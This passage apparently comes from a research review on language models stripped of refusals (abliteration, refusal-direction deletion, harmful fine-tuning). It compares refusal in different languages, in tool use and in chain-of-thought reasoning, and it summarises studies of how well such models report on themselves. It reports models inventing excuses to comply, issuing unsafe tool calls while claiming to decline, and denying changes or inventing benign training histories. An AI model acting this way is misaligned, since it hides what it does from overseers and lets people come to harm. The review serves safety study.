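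A separate test supports this reading. Nawal and colleagues asked the models to summarize in English the goal of each harmful request. The four small models managed this for 99.2% of the English requests, but for only 10.0% to 48.4% of those in Igbo, Swahili, Lao and Haitian Creole. When the requests were in those four languages, the share of the small models' answers that were harmful fell from 64.3% to 52.7%. Estimated refusals stayed near 25%, while unusable answers rose from 8.2% to 22.0%.

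Suppose a stripped model gives harmful answers to 90 of 100 requests in English and 70 of 100 in Hindi. If the audit's Hindi shares applied, only about 9 of the 30 non-harmful Hindi answers would be real refusals, and for a stripped model the number would presumably be lower. The drop in harmful answers would therefore overstate how much caution the model had regained in Hindi.

Counting refusals instead of harmful answers produces the opposite error, because WildGuard's refusal label treats any answer that isn't a refusal as compliance. A confused reply in Bashkir would count as compliance with a harmful request, and some of the very high compliance that Ivanova found in Bashkir and Tajik may come from such replies. Even in Belarusian, after the English refusal direction was removed, 99% of answers counted as compliance but only 91% as harmful.

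Measuring whether a model fetches the page avoids both errors, because nobody has to interpret an answer. On average, the ten models fetched the page for 46.9% of harmful requests in English and 67.4% in the other six languages, and every model's average rose. In the four closed models, fetching rose from 39.1% in English to 73.3% in Igbo for harmful requests but stayed near 95% in both languages for harmless ones, so the increase was not just a greater readiness to use tools. If stripped models behave similarly, switching away from English is more likely to remove a few remaining refusals than to bring any back.

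### Longer conversations

There is little direct evidence on longer conversations. Young, Wang and colleagues, and Ivanova all scored single replies to single requests, so they could not have detected a model that complies at first and refuses later. Attacks that gradually overcome an ordinary model's refusals over several turns don't provide this evidence, because they test refusals that the model still has.

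*Applying Refusal-Vector Ablation to Llama 3.1 70B Agents* (Lermen, Dziemian and Pimpale, 2024) comes closest to testing this. The model, with its refusals removed, worked through tasks in several steps and saw the result of each step before taking the next. But Lermen and colleagues scored only the final output, which shows whether the model finished a harmful task but not whether it hesitated or objected along the way. They acknowledge that a model may have refused at some step.

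There are reasons to expect either outcome. Chua and colleagues found that the harm and refusal signals in jailbroken models return once the model is writing its harmful answer. The model reads that answer again before its next turn, so the signals might be stronger on the second request than on the first. But language models also tend to continue patterns in the text they read, so earlier compliance is a strong cue to comply again. Small changes at the start of an answer were enough to switch a base model between refusing and complying, and several pages of compliance are a much larger cue.

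An experiment to settle this would give the same final request to a model before and after its refusals were removed, in four kinds of conversation:

- The request comes first, with nothing before it.
- Several harmless requests and answers come first.
- Several harmful requests come first, and the model complies with them.
- The same harmful requests come first, but the experimenter replaces the model's answers with harmless text of similar length.

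Comparing the first two conversations would show the effect of length alone. Comparing the third and fourth would show whether the model's own harmful answers have an effect beyond that of the user's harmful requests. The user's turns should follow a fixed script so that every version of the model gets the same conversation. Judges should score every turn and separate refusals from warnings and evasive answers. Testing a second method of removing refusals would help rule out the possibility that the first edit was incomplete.

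A model may comply at first and refuse later by chance, even if the earlier conversation has no effect. Suppose a stripped model refuses each request with a probability of 5%, regardless of earlier turns. The probability that it complies on the first turn is 0.95, and the probability that it refuses at least once in the next nine is 1 − 0.95⁹, or about 0.37. About 35% of ten-turn conversations would then contain an initial compliance followed by a refusal. A single example of this pattern is therefore weak evidence that the conversation affected the model's behavior, and the experiment has to compare refusal rates at the same turn under different histories. Detecting a rise from 5% to 10% with 80% power would take roughly 430 conversations with each type of history.

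### Refusing in words and refusing to act

Tools let a model do more than write about a harmful act. It can also produce a tool call, a structured instruction for other software to do something, such as send a message or open a file. The model can refuse in words and still make the call, or withhold the call without refusing in words.

Lermen and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B refused harmful requests far more often in chat than when using tools, before they edited the model. They gave it simulated email, files and cryptocurrency, along with web access, and tested it on 28 harmful tasks, including bribing an official. The model refused all 28 when asked for advice on them in chat. When asked to carry them out, it completed 18 and refused 7.

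They then deleted a refusal direction with a method developed for chat. Only 2 of the 28 tasks still failed, apparently neither because of a refusal. In this case, removing refusals in chat also removed the refusals to act. But the test was small, with only seven refusals to remove, and for some tasks they relied on the model's own report that it had succeeded.

Newer unedited models show the same gap. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open models on matched requests. Refusal rates fell by 15.5 to 84.4 percentage points when the models had tools and an instruction to use them. Llama 3.1 8B's rate fell the most, from 94.1% to 9.6%. Part of the drop occurred even when the models could see the tools but were instructed to reply in ordinary prose.

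The models still recognized harm in the tool setting, where a harm direction taken from chat distinguished harmful from harmless requests with an AUC of 0.76 to 0.91. But at the same strength of harm signal, they were less likely to refuse with tools than without. Recognition of harm therefore carries over to tool use better than refusal does, much as it often outlasts refusal in stripped models.

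Rodríguez and colleagues also deleted refusal directions gradually. Among requests that a model originally refused both in chat and when it had tools, refusals to act broke down after a weaker deletion than refusals in chat. They consider this result only suggestive. If it holds generally, an incomplete edit would leave a model that still refuses in chat but acts when it has tools. However, they deleted one direction taken from tool requests and another common to both settings. Ordinary abliteration deletes a direction taken from chat alone, which could leave more of the refusals to act.

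#### Stripped models and models with web search

*Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (Yu, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) compared four open models with abliterated versions of the same models and found that giving an ordinary model web search can make it less safe than an abliterated model. The refusal rates below are for harmful tasks from the SafeArena benchmark, and the web-search column is for one of the two web agents built for the study.

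| Model | Original, no search | Original, web search | Abliterated, no search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 90% | 67% | 10% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 88% | 61% | 24% |
| Mistral 7B | 86% | 57% | 46% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 82% | 62% | 58% |

Web search lowered refusals in all four original models. Whether they then refused as rarely as their modified versions depends mostly on how well the modification removed refusals. The abliterated Llama still refused 58% of the tasks, so the original Llama with web search looks about as compliant. The abliterated Qwen refused only 10%, far less than the original Qwen with web search.

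The comparison doesn't include an abliterated model with web search, so it can't show whether refusals return when such a model gains a tool, or whether search would remove the many refusals that remained in the abliterated Llama and Mistral. Yu and colleagues found that a single retrieved document lowered refusals about as much as many documents, and that better search results made little difference. They suggest that an instruction to search and summarize may shift a model from judging the request to completing the task. If that explanation is right, an abliterated model would probably refuse less with search, too. A judge scored refusals from the model's final answer, so the rates measure verbal refusal even though the model had a tool.

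#### Scoring the tool call itself

In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) scored models' tool use separately from their written responses. They gave five models tools from finance, healthcare, education and law, such as one that retrieves a patient's record. They then used fixed rules to check each call for 20 forbidden actions, such as requesting protected data or leaving a required approval blank, so no judge had to interpret the wording.

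Under ordinary prompting, unedited models still made an unsafe tool call 10% to 52% of the time on requests they had refused in chat. In one response, Gemma 3 27B declined to open a privileged legal file, wrote that it would not execute the call, and issued it anyway, so counting refusals would misclassify the response as safe.

Gupta and colleagues then deleted each model's refusal direction, which they had taken from chat, and measured both behaviors again on harmful requests. The table leaves out Gemma because the edit made its output in the tool test gibberish.

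| Model | Refused in chat | Made any tool call | Made an unsafe call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command R 7B | 68% → 33% | 13.5% → 23.0% | 12.0% → 18.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 49% → 33% | 42.5% → 47.0% | 32.5% → 35.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 71% → 59% | 74.0% → 56.5% | 45.0% → 36.0% |
| Qwen3 14B | 78% → 94% | 59.0% → 37.0% | 46.0% → 23.5% |

None of these models had its refusals fully removed. Deleting a refusal direction is supposed to leave a model's responses to harmless requests nearly unchanged, and only Command R's direction passed the standard check for this. Command R is also the clearest case in the table. Its refusals in chat fell by half, and its unsafe tool calls rose by 6 points (95% interval 2 to 10). Mistral's refusals also fell and its unsafe calls rose, but the rise in unsafe calls could be chance. In Qwen, refusals rose after the edit and unsafe calls fell. Refusals in chat and unsafe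 tool calls therefore moved in opposite directions in all three models.

Llama is the exception, because it made fewer unsafe tool calls after the edit even though it refused less in chat. The drop came from making fewer calls of any kind. The unsafe share of the calls it still made rose from 61% to 64%, whereas it should have fallen if the model had become more careful.

Lermen and colleagues got a very different result from the same model, Llama 3.1 70B, which failed or refused only 2 of 28 harmful tasks after their edit. The two studies used different tasks and scoring, and their edits also differed in strength. The later study's edit lowered Llama's refusals in chat by only 12 points, so it is a poor test of whether refusals return after a successful removal. In that study, Llama's directions for chat and tool use had a cosine of only 0.21, so deleting the chat direction would leave about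 98% of the tool-use direction's length. This could explain why unsafe calls didn't rise, but not why they fell.

The fall in Llama's tool calls could reflect refusal, a switch to answering in prose, or a loss of skill with tools. Researchers could distinguish these by giving the edited model matched harmless tasks. If it also makes fewer calls on those, the edit has made it less inclined or less able to use tools in general. Gupta and colleagues report the edited models' tool calls only for harmful requests, so Llama's apparent caution may just be a loss of skill.

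## Safety reasoning in the chain of thought

A reasoning model writes a chain of thought before its final answer. This text may describe a request as illegal, cite a rule against it or weigh the harm it could do, but a model stripped of its refusals can write all of this and still comply. Most of the evidence on whether such text affects the answer comes from models that were not deliberately stripped. Their chain of thought can determine whether they refuse, but most of the deliberation about safety in it doesn't change the answer. The evidence on stripped models is mainly individual examples, in which the chain of thought no longer cites rules but still contains a vaguer caution.

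### Where a reasoning model can settle on refusing

An ordinary chat model starts its answer as soon as the prompt ends, so it has to choose whether to refuse by the first few words. A reasoning model could make this choice while processing the prompt, while writing the chain of thought, or when moving from the chain of thought to the answer. An edit that removes refusal at one of these stages may leave it at another.

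Whether a reasoning model will refuse is partly predictable before it starts reasoning. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, trained probes on the activations of four open reasoning models at the first token of the chain of thought. The probes predicted whether the final answer would be a refusal with an AUC of 0.84 to 0.95, while probes given only the first word did little better than chance. However, a probe can score well by distinguishing requests that are nearly always refused from those that almost never are, so the result doesn't show that the outcome for any one prompt is fixed in advance.

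Refusal can also weaken just before the answer. In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) trained a probe to predict refusal and applied it throughout the chain of thought. In reasoning models that often comply with harmful requests, the refusal score stayed high for most of the reasoning and then fell sharply in the last few tokens before the answer. Safer models showed little or no drop. The probe's examples of refusal came from harmful requests and its examples of non-refusal from ordinary chat, so its score may partly reflect harm, which models encode separately from refusal. But when the researchers switched off a small set of attention heads that worked against refusal at the end of the reasoning, the success rate of harmful requests fell below 10%, which suggests that the models were ready to refuse until the last few tokens.

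### Training models to reason over safety rules

Some developers train models to reason about safety explicitly, using a method called deliberative alignment. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, describe the steps:

1. A developer gives a reasoning model a request together with the safety rules that apply to it. The model writes a chain of thought and an answer.
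2. A second model scores the results, and the developer discards the bad ones.
3. The developer removes the rules from the prompt and trains the target model on what is left: the request, the chain of thought and the answer. The target model therefore has to learn to bring up the rules without seeing them.
4. Reinforcement learning often follows, with a judge model rewarding safe answers.

This training produces text that looks like deliberation, which makes it harder to interpret what a model writes once its refusals are removed. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a further step, in which a separate model rewrites the chains of thought before training so that they read as general reasoning about safety principles rather than recitations of policy. Natural-sounding moral reasoning can therefore be as much a trained pattern as a quoted rule.

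Training a model to reason about safety doesn't fully replace what it did before. Pathmanathan and Huang used seven teacher models to train six student models, some of them larger than their teachers. For many of the requests that got an unsafe answer, the same model answered safely in more than half of eight attempts. The unsafe answers were also closer to what the model would have produced before the training. When they chose, from eight answers, the one whose activations least resembled the original model's, successful attacks fell by 28% to 35% on average across three benchmarks. The leftover behavior here is compliance rather than harmlessness, but it still shows that a model can learn a new way of reasoning and keep an older tendency that decides some of its answers.

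### How the chain of thought affects refusal

If a model's refusal were fixed before it began to reason, different chains of thought for the same prompt should all lead to the same result. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi tested this on four open models in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025, revised 2026). Three of the models are distilled, meaning they learned to reason by imitating a larger model's output. The fourth, gpt-oss-20b, was trained with deliberative alignment.

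The researchers assembled 1,946 harmful and borderline prompts, and added 500 more borderline ones for this test because gpt-oss-20b refused so much of the original set. For each prompt, a model wrote five chains of thought and then five answers from each chain, up to 25 answers in total. A judge that saw only the prompt and the answer scored compliance from 0 to 1:

score = (1 − refusal) × (specificity + convincingness) / 2

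Refusal is 1 if the answer declines and 0 otherwise, and the other two ratings also run from 0 to 1.

Suppose a prompt has two chains of thought, and every answer from one scores 0 while every answer from the other scores 1. The standard deviation of the scores is 0.5 across all the answers but 0 within each chain. The table gives the actual averages over all prompts.

| Model | Standard deviation, all answers to a prompt | Standard deviation, answers from the same chain | Drop |
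|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.212 | 0.108 | 49% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.230 | 0.118 | 49% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.105 | 0.065 | 38% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.045 | 0.003 | 93% |

The chains of thought for a given prompt differ only because of random sampling, and the answer depends only on the prompt and the text written so far. If answers from different chains differ systematically, the text of the chains must be the cause.

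The averages overstate the effect, though, because each chain has only five answers. Suppose that one of 25 answers from five chains complies by chance. The standard deviation of all 25 is √(0.04 × 0.96), or 0.196. The chain with that answer has a standard deviation of √(0.2 × 0.8), or 0.4, and the other four have 0, so the average standard deviation within chains is 0.08. That is a drop of 59%, even though the chain had no influence. The drops for the three distilled models are therefore weak evidence by themselves. The drop for gpt-oss-20b is too large to explain this way.

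Better evidence comes from prompts for which some chains always led to refusal and others always to compliance. Yamaguchi and colleagues examined 32 such prompts for the distilled Llama and 32 for gpt-oss-20b. For one prompt about identity theft, they sampled ten answers from each of the distilled Llama's five chains. All ten answers from a given chain received the same score, which was 0 for three chains and 1 for the other two. For prompts like this, the chain of thought determines whether the model refuses.

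In the distilled Llama, the first sentence of the chain of thought often determined the outcome. On the identity theft prompt, an opening that presented the task as something the model itself was trying to figure out led to an average score of 0.98 over 15 attempts, but another opening of this kind scored only 0.18. An opening that described someone asking the model for the information led to 0.00, even though it raised no objection, and neither did the opening that scored 0.98. The same openings had broadly similar effects on the distilled Qwen, which learned from the same teacher. This looks more like a learned association between stock openings and outcomes than like moral deliberation.

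In gpt-oss-20b the outcome formed more gradually over the chain of thought. Reblitz-Richardson found that this model's own reasoning can change whether it refuses, in either direction. When the experimenter determined which way the reasoning leaned, all 7 harmless requests switched to refusal and 6 of 10 harmful requests switched to compliance (5 of 10 in a repeat). With 10 requests, the 95% interval for the 6-of-10 result runs from about 31% to 83%. Because the experimenter set the direction, the result doesn't show how often reasoning reverses this model's refusals unprompted.

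Ri and colleagues measured how often ordinary safety discussion changes the answer. They looked for points where the text switched between leaning toward refusal and leaning toward compliance. Between 15% and 34% of chains had at least one switch. They then cut the chain just before and just after each switch and sampled 100 answers from each cut. Depending on the model, 71% to 92% of the switches had no statistically significant effect on the answer. About three-quarters occurred when at least 95% of answers already had the same label. When a switch had an effect, it nearly always moved the answers in the same direction as the text.

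These results are consistent with those of Yamaguchi and colleagues, who deliberately chose prompts for which the chain strongly affected the answer. On Ri and colleagues' broader mix of prompts, answers generated repeatedly from the same first fifth of a chain nearly always agreed. Turning reasoning on or off left the majority outcome unchanged for 70% to 97% of prompts. Safety discussion can determine the answer, but the outcome is usually settled before the discussion appears.

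### Safety reasoning after the refusal direction is deleted

Yamaguchi and colleagues also deleted refusal directions from their four models. They took one direction from the tokens at the end of the prompt and another from the chain-of-thought tokens. The two directions overlap little, which suggests that refusal in these models depends on more than one direction. The table shows the share of refusals on 487 prompts not used to find the directions.

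| Model | No edit | Prompt direction deleted | Chain-of-thought direction deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 93.4% | 7.0% | 3.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 60.0% | 8.5% | 7.5% |
| Distilled Llama | 38.7% | 10.1% | 0.4% |
| Distilled Qwen | 29.8% | 4.1% | 3.9% |

The edits look less successful on 24 prompts that all four models had always refused, where average compliance scores ranged from 0.29 to 0.89. Neither direction worked better for every model. The distilled Llama scored 0.89 with the chain-of-thought direction deleted and 0.29 with the prompt direction deleted, but the distilled Qwen scored higher with the prompt direction deleted.

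A low score can result from unfinished reasoning rather than remaining refusals. After the prompt direction was removed, gpt-oss-20b failed to finish 39.9% of its chains of thought on these prompts. Those attempts scored 0, although nearly all the answers it completed were compliant.

Yamaguchi and colleagues conclude that deleting a direction increases compliance less reliably in reasoning models than in chat models, though they relied on earlier results for chat models rather than testing both types side by side. The edits also did more damage, typically lowering scores on tests of mathematics, science and general reasoning by 5% to 30% of their original value. This complicates any claim about lost safety reasoning, because a model that reasons worse in general may also reason worse about harm.

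The researchers print before-and-after examples, two of them from gpt-oss-20b. In the first, about setting up a drug laboratory, the original chain of thought labels the request as disallowed, includes the policy category and concludes that the model must refuse. The edited model's chain of thought contains no mention of a policy. It includes a suggestion that the user might be a scientist or an entrepreneur, a note to be careful about legality, and a comment that one phrase in the request sounds clandestine. The model then provides the requested content.

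In the second example, about harming animals, the model cites policy in the original chain and refuses. In the edited chain, it repeatedly warns against giving usable instructions but decides to treat the request as fiction, then says so at the start of its answer and complies. In both examples, the model no longer reasoned from explicit rules but remained generally cautious. This caution affected how it framed the answer but did not stop it from giving harmful content.

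The other edited models also still mentioned law and danger, but often for a different purpose. In the original distilled Llama, illegality was a reason to give no instructions. After the edit, security checks and the risk of getting caught appeared in its chain of thought as practical obstacles. A keyword count could include both as safety reasoning, so a useful count would have to record each statement's purpose.

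Yamaguchi and colleagues do not count how often each kind of reasoning survives. *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark for judging the safety of chains of thought, would be a good source for such a count because it includes reasoning from Qwen3-8B, Gemma 4 E4B and abliterated versions of both. The answers need a separate count, since a model can give a safe answer after unsafe reasoning, as well as the reverse. In one of the benchmark's examples, the original Qwen3-8B writes out harmful strategies in its chain of thought and then refuses, while the abliterated version gives harmful content in both its reasoning and its answer.

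### Concerns that models state and then reason past

Models can also lose their refusals by accident and still write about harm. In *Self-Jailbreaking*, Yong and Bach (2026) studied nine open models given further reasoning training on harmless problems, mainly in mathematics, science and code. The models gave harmful answers to fewer than 5% of 313 harmful requests before this training and to 60% to 95% afterwards.

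In 20% to 60% of these harmful answers, the chain of thought contained at least one sentence that excused the request. Such a sentence might describe the user as a security professional or the question as hypothetical, although the user had said neither. Yong and Bach call this self-jailbreaking. In more than 85% of such cases, the chain of thought had also correctly described the request as harmful or illegal. The edited gpt-oss-20b generates similar excuses that involve an imagined scientist or work of fiction.

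When asked directly, the reasoning models labeled 95% to 99% of the requests unsafe. But every request in the test was harmful, so a model that always answered "unsafe" would have scored 100%. The chains of thought are better evidence of recognition, because nobody had asked the models to judge the request.

Yong and Bach tested whether the excuses had an effect, using 102 examples from one model, s1.1-7B. They had the model rewrite each excusing sentence until it no longer excused the request, then compared the activations for the two versions. The excuse raised a compliance score by 3.1 and lowered a perceived-harm score by 2.9, while the rewritten sentence changed each by at most 0.2. Both scores measure the model's activations, not its answers. In a separate experiment, strengthening the perceived-harm signal right after the excuse brought back refusals. The model therefore still had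 a harm signal that could affect its answer, and the excuse had weakened it.

Adding 50 examples of safety reasoning to the training data raised the refusal rate above 95%. Yet about 37% of the new model's safe answers followed a chain of thought that contained an excuse. Such excuses preceded harmful answers in the earlier model, so they are a poor predictor of whether an answer will be harmful.

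*Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms* (2026) also argues that reasoning training masks safe behavior without erasing it. Fine-tuning designed to reactivate that behavior brought harmful answers close to zero on two benchmarks. But fine-tuning can also teach a model to refuse from scratch, so the low rate alone doesn't show that the old behavior was still there.

When a model mentions harm and then complies, it may have recognized that it should refuse and continued anyway, or it may have already settled on complying and then added a warning. *HarmThoughts* (Kakkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) labels the first case "refusal suppression" and the second "performative safety". The warnings in the second case are much like the disclaimers that models whose refusals have been removed attach to their final answers. The label "risk acknowledgment" covers sentences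 in which the model notes a danger without resolving what to do about it.

Their collection has 56,931 sentences from 1,018 harmful or partly harmful chains of thought, written by four unedited open models. It contains 296 sentences of refusal suppression, 678 of performative safety and 2,919 of risk acknowledgment. Explicit overriding is therefore rare. In about 70% of the chains that developed harmful content, the five sentences before it began contained neither a safety concern nor an excuse.

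These counts also provide a baseline for stripped models. The researchers selected chains with harmful content, yet the unedited models still wrote an average of 4.8 sentences per chain noting risks, referring to rules or suggesting safer alternatives. If a stripped model writes about as many, it has kept no more safety language than ordinary models use when they comply.

The labels are weaker evidence of whether safety statements affect the answer. A model assigned most of them, after human annotators had agreed well on a small sample. More importantly, the label depends on what comes next, so a sentence saying that an activity is illegal counts as risk acknowledgment before a refusal and as performative safety before harmful content. The performative safety label therefore can't show that the sentence had no effect, since the answer might have been more detailed without it.

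### How to tell what the safety text does

When a model whose refusals have been removed writes about safety in its chain of thought, that text might affect the answer or have no effect on it. In either case, the model might be imitating its training data. The distilled models, for example, probably learned their stock openings from a teacher model, and those openings still determined some answers.

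The policy citations in gpt-oss-20b most likely come from imitation, since deliberative alignment trains models to write this kind of text. The excuses that Yong and Bach found are harder to explain this way, because typical phrases such as "maybe the user" did not appear in the 1,000 reasoning examples used to train s1.1. The model could still have learned them earlier, including in pretraining.

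The examples from edited models best fit the idea that caution accompanies the answer without changing it, because the models voice caution and then provide the content. But a few printed examples can't rule out that the caution made the answers less complete.

Yamaguchi and colleagues deleted the direction at every token, so the edit could have changed the reasoning, the step from reasoning to answer, or both. Swapping chains of thought between the original model and its stripped version would show which of these it changed. The table gives the predictions for a request that the original refuses and the stripped version answers.

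| Who wrote the chain | Who answers | If the edit acts through the reasoning | If the edit acts at the step to the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Stripped version | Refusal | Compliance |
| Stripped version | Original | Compliance | Refusal |

To test whether cautious sentences in the chain of thought affect the answer, a researcher could take chains of thought from a stripped model, replace those sentences with neutral ones of similar length, and sample many answers from both versions. Judges who see only the answers would rate how complete and usable they are instead of counting refusals, because a stripped model may rarely refuse with either version. If the answers became more complete without the cautious sentences, those sentences had been limiting the answers.

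The test also needs to include harmless requests, because cautious text that makes a model less helpful with everything is weak evidence of a disposition against harm. Ri and colleagues found that adding safety reminders to the reasoning of Olmo-3-7B-Think cut compliance with harmful requests from 71% to between 31% and 38%, but raised refusals of harmless requests from 21% to between 44% and 49%.

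Testing whether the safety reasoning is imitation requires control over the training. A developer could train two copies of a model on the same requests and answers, using chains of thought that cite rules for one copy and versions rewritten without the citations for the other. The developer would then remove refusals from both copies in the same way. If only the first copy still cited rules, the citations would be learned wording. If it also answered harmful requests less completely than the second copy, the learned wording would be providing some protection.

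## What stripped models say about themselves

A model that now answers harmful requests may still describe itself as an assistant that refuses them. There is little direct evidence, but it suggests that abliterated models often do this. These descriptions are a poor guide to how the model will respond to harmful requests, partly because models are bad at reporting changes in their own safety behavior. Training that makes a model broadly misaligned, by contrast, does change how it describes itself.

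Researchers ask models three questions, and the answers can disagree. The answer to "What would you do?" is a prediction, which researchers can check against later behavior. The answer to "What did you just do?" describes a response the model can reread in the conversation. Nobody can directly check the answer to "What do you value?", but researchers can compare it with the model's conduct.

### What would you do?

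Models with their refusals intact are fairly good at predicting when they will refuse. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* found that four such models were right 80% to 96% of the time, but that some models overstate their caution. Claude Sonnet 4 wrongly predicted a refusal 60 times and wrongly predicted compliance only 3 times. Llama 3.1 405B was right about 98.9% of the requests it nearly always refused, but only 68.7% of those it nearly always answered. A stripped model that overstates its caution may therefore have done so before its refusals were removed, and researchers need the original model's predictions for comparison.

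The usual measure of this kind of self-knowledge breaks down for stripped models. Sensitivity is

d′ = z(H) − z(F),

where H is the share of refused requests for which the model had predicted a refusal, F is the share of answered requests for which it had predicted one, and z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. A fully stripped model refuses nothing, so H is undefined and only F is left. If the model predicts a refusal for 90 of 100 harmful requests and then answers them all, F is 0.9. That number shows that the model is wrong about itself, but not whether it can tell apart the requests it used to refuse from those it used to answer.

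In *Behind Harmful Compliance*, Kabir and Tiganj (2026) stripped Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B using abliteration, harmful fine-tuning, or reinforcement learning that rewarded harmful answers, then asked the resulting models about themselves. The abliterated and reward-trained models still reported that they were very likely to refuse harmful requests, and they rated their own harmful compliance no higher than the original models rated theirs. The harmfully fine-tuned models avoided giving a rating. Most of the stripped Qwen models denied that anyone had changed them, and several of the stripped Llama models made up a history of harmless fine-tuning.

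The models' reports that they often refuse were false. On a pooled set of harmful requests, the abliterated Llama complied with 77.6%, compared with 23.3% for the original Llama, and the abliterated Qwen complied with 68.7%, compared with 23.6% for the original Qwen. The evidence is thin, since it covers only two model families with one training run per method. Kabir and Tiganj also used a setting that always produces the same answer to the same prompt, so the answers could be less consistent than they look.

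The models may also have described what a safe assistant should do instead of predicting what they would do themselves. Kabir and Tiganj separately asked them how strongly a safe assistant should refuse particular requests. The reward-trained models and the abliterated Llama gave much the same answers as the originals, which fits the earlier evidence that moral judgment often remains after refusal is removed. A model that has learned what a safe assistant should do, and that it is one, can predict a refusal without using any information about its own behavior.

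#### Reporting a change in safety

A model could be wrong about its present behavior and still detect that something had changed. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 213 fine-tuned versions of Qwen3 14B and Gemma 3 12B from Hugging Face. Their makers had trained them for many purposes, so any change in safety could be a side effect that nobody had intended or described.

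The researchers therefore had to work out the correct answers themselves. They gave each fine-tuned model and its original the same 1,523 harmful requests in 13 categories, such as fraud and privacy. A judge scored every answer from 1 to 5 for harmful compliance. For each category, the shift is

Δ = (fine-tuned model's average score) − (original model's average score).

If the original model averages 1.4 on fraud and the fine-tuned version averages 2.6, the shift is +1.2 and the correct report is "riskier". A clearly negative shift means "safer", and a shift near zero means "unchanged". For longer reports, a language model compared the two sets of answers ten times, each time describing the difference in 200 to 300 words. The judge that graded the fine-tuned model's own report gave most weight to points that recurred across the ten descriptions.

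The table shows the percentage of times models named the right direction. Random guessing would be right 33.3% of the time. The add-on is a small module that the researchers trained to make a model report such changes. It had two designs, and the figures are for the one with the higher average score. "New" marks models or categories left out of the module's training.

| Models and categories | Model tested | Without add-on | Always giving the commonest training label | With add-on |
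|---|---|---|---|---|
| New models, familiar categories | Qwen | 12.9 | 64.6 | 72.6 |
| | Gemma | 29.4 | 53.7 | 60.6 |
| Familiar models, new categories | Qwen | 26.7 | 43.7 | 66.9 |
| | Gemma | 23.2 | 45.0 | 61.2 |
| New models, new categories | Qwen | 22.3 | 48.4 | 56.3 |
| | Gemma | 31.8 | 51.0 | 51.9 |

Without the add-on, the models scored below chance every time. Guessing at random among the three labels would score about a third, so a score as low as 12.9% suggests that the models tend to give the same answer regardless of the question, or give answers that fit none of the labels.

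The add-on helps, but less than its accuracy suggests. In the hardest test, Gemma with the add-on barely beat a rule that always gives the same label, and it did worse than random guessing on a score that weights the three labels equally (26.3 against 31.3). A separate classifier trained on the model's activations did about as well overall as the model with the add-on, so the activations evidently contain some information about the change.

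Most of these models had not been stripped. Removing refusals changes behavior far more than ordinary fine-tuning usually does, and a larger change might be easier for a model to report. But the denials and invented histories that Kabir and Tiganj collected provide no evidence that it is.

### What did you just do?

A question about an answer the model has already given should be easier, because the model can read what it wrote. Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, tested ten open models on 1,085 harmful requests. In one condition each model answered freely, and in the other it continued from a harmful opening that the experimenters supplied. They then asked, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?"

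On requests where the forced opening changed whether the model refused, models claimed on average 25.3% of the forced answers as intended. Qwen3 14B was best at telling forced answers from free ones, claiming 12.7% of the forced answers and about 87% of the free ones. Models with 3 or 4 billion parameters showed little or no ability to tell them apart.

When models disowned an answer, they usually appealed to safety or to a lack of intent. About half of the Llama models' explanations cited policy or ethical guidelines, and about half of the Gemma models' cited a failure of safety protocols. Disowning harm is a form of harmlessness, but it mostly didn't outlast refusal. When Nguyen and colleagues deleted the refusal direction from six models, the difference between the two claim rates shrank to within 6 points of zero in all six. In four of them, this was mainly because the edited models now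 claimed the forced harmful answers as their own.

Those four models had not necessarily lost any self-knowledge. Before the edit, they typically refused these requests when answering freely, so a forced harmful answer was easy to tell apart from a free one. After the edit, many of their free answers were probably harmful too. If a model would have written much the same thing freely, it isn't badly wrong to say that it meant the forced answer. The effect also wasn't always specific to refusal. Deleting a random direction reduced the difference in the four smaller models, and in Qwen3 14B it did so about as much as deleting the refusal direction. The result is clearest in Gemma 3 27B, where random deletions left the difference at about 18 points and deleting the refusal direction cut it to 2.4.

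The wording of the question also matters. When Nguyen and colleagues asked instead whether anyone had tampered with the answer, three Qwen3 models almost always answered no, whether the answer was free or forced. Two of those models had been fairly good at identifying forced answers as unintended, so in many cases they must have answered both that the answer was unintended and that nobody had tampered with it.

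Agnihotri and colleagues had models label whether answers to harmful requests were refusals, then compared the labels with those of ChatGPT-5, the judge that had agreed best with people. SmolLM2 and GLM-4 labeled nearly all of their own family's answers as refusals, including some that ChatGPT-5 counted as compliance, and Qwen3's labels also indicated near-perfect refusal. The disagreement with ChatGPT-5 was larger for answers from abliterated models, where several judges failed to recognize refusals.

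Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that models fail to recognize their own refusal state after abliteration. But the judges in their published comparison are the unmodified models, so it shows original models misreading the answers of their edited versions. It doesn't show whether edited models misread their own answers. The comparison also tests reading more than introspection, since small judges often misread refusals in any model's answers.

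### What do you value?

Questions about values produce different results, but the best evidence comes from models that researchers had made broadly misaligned. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) fine-tuned copies of three sizes of GPT-4.1, some on 800 trivia questions with wrong answers and others on 6,000 coding tasks with insecure solutions. Both kinds of training can cause emergent misalignment. They then trained the same copies on correct answers or secure code to reverse the effect.

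At each stage they scored the models' answers to 320 provocative prompts, asked the models to choose between harmless and harmful intentions in hypothetical situations, and had them rate themselves. The self-rating combined four formats. In one, the model had to answer an unrelated question in one of two languages, and its choice of language indicated which trait it was claiming, so it could not rely on a stock sentence about being a harmless assistant.

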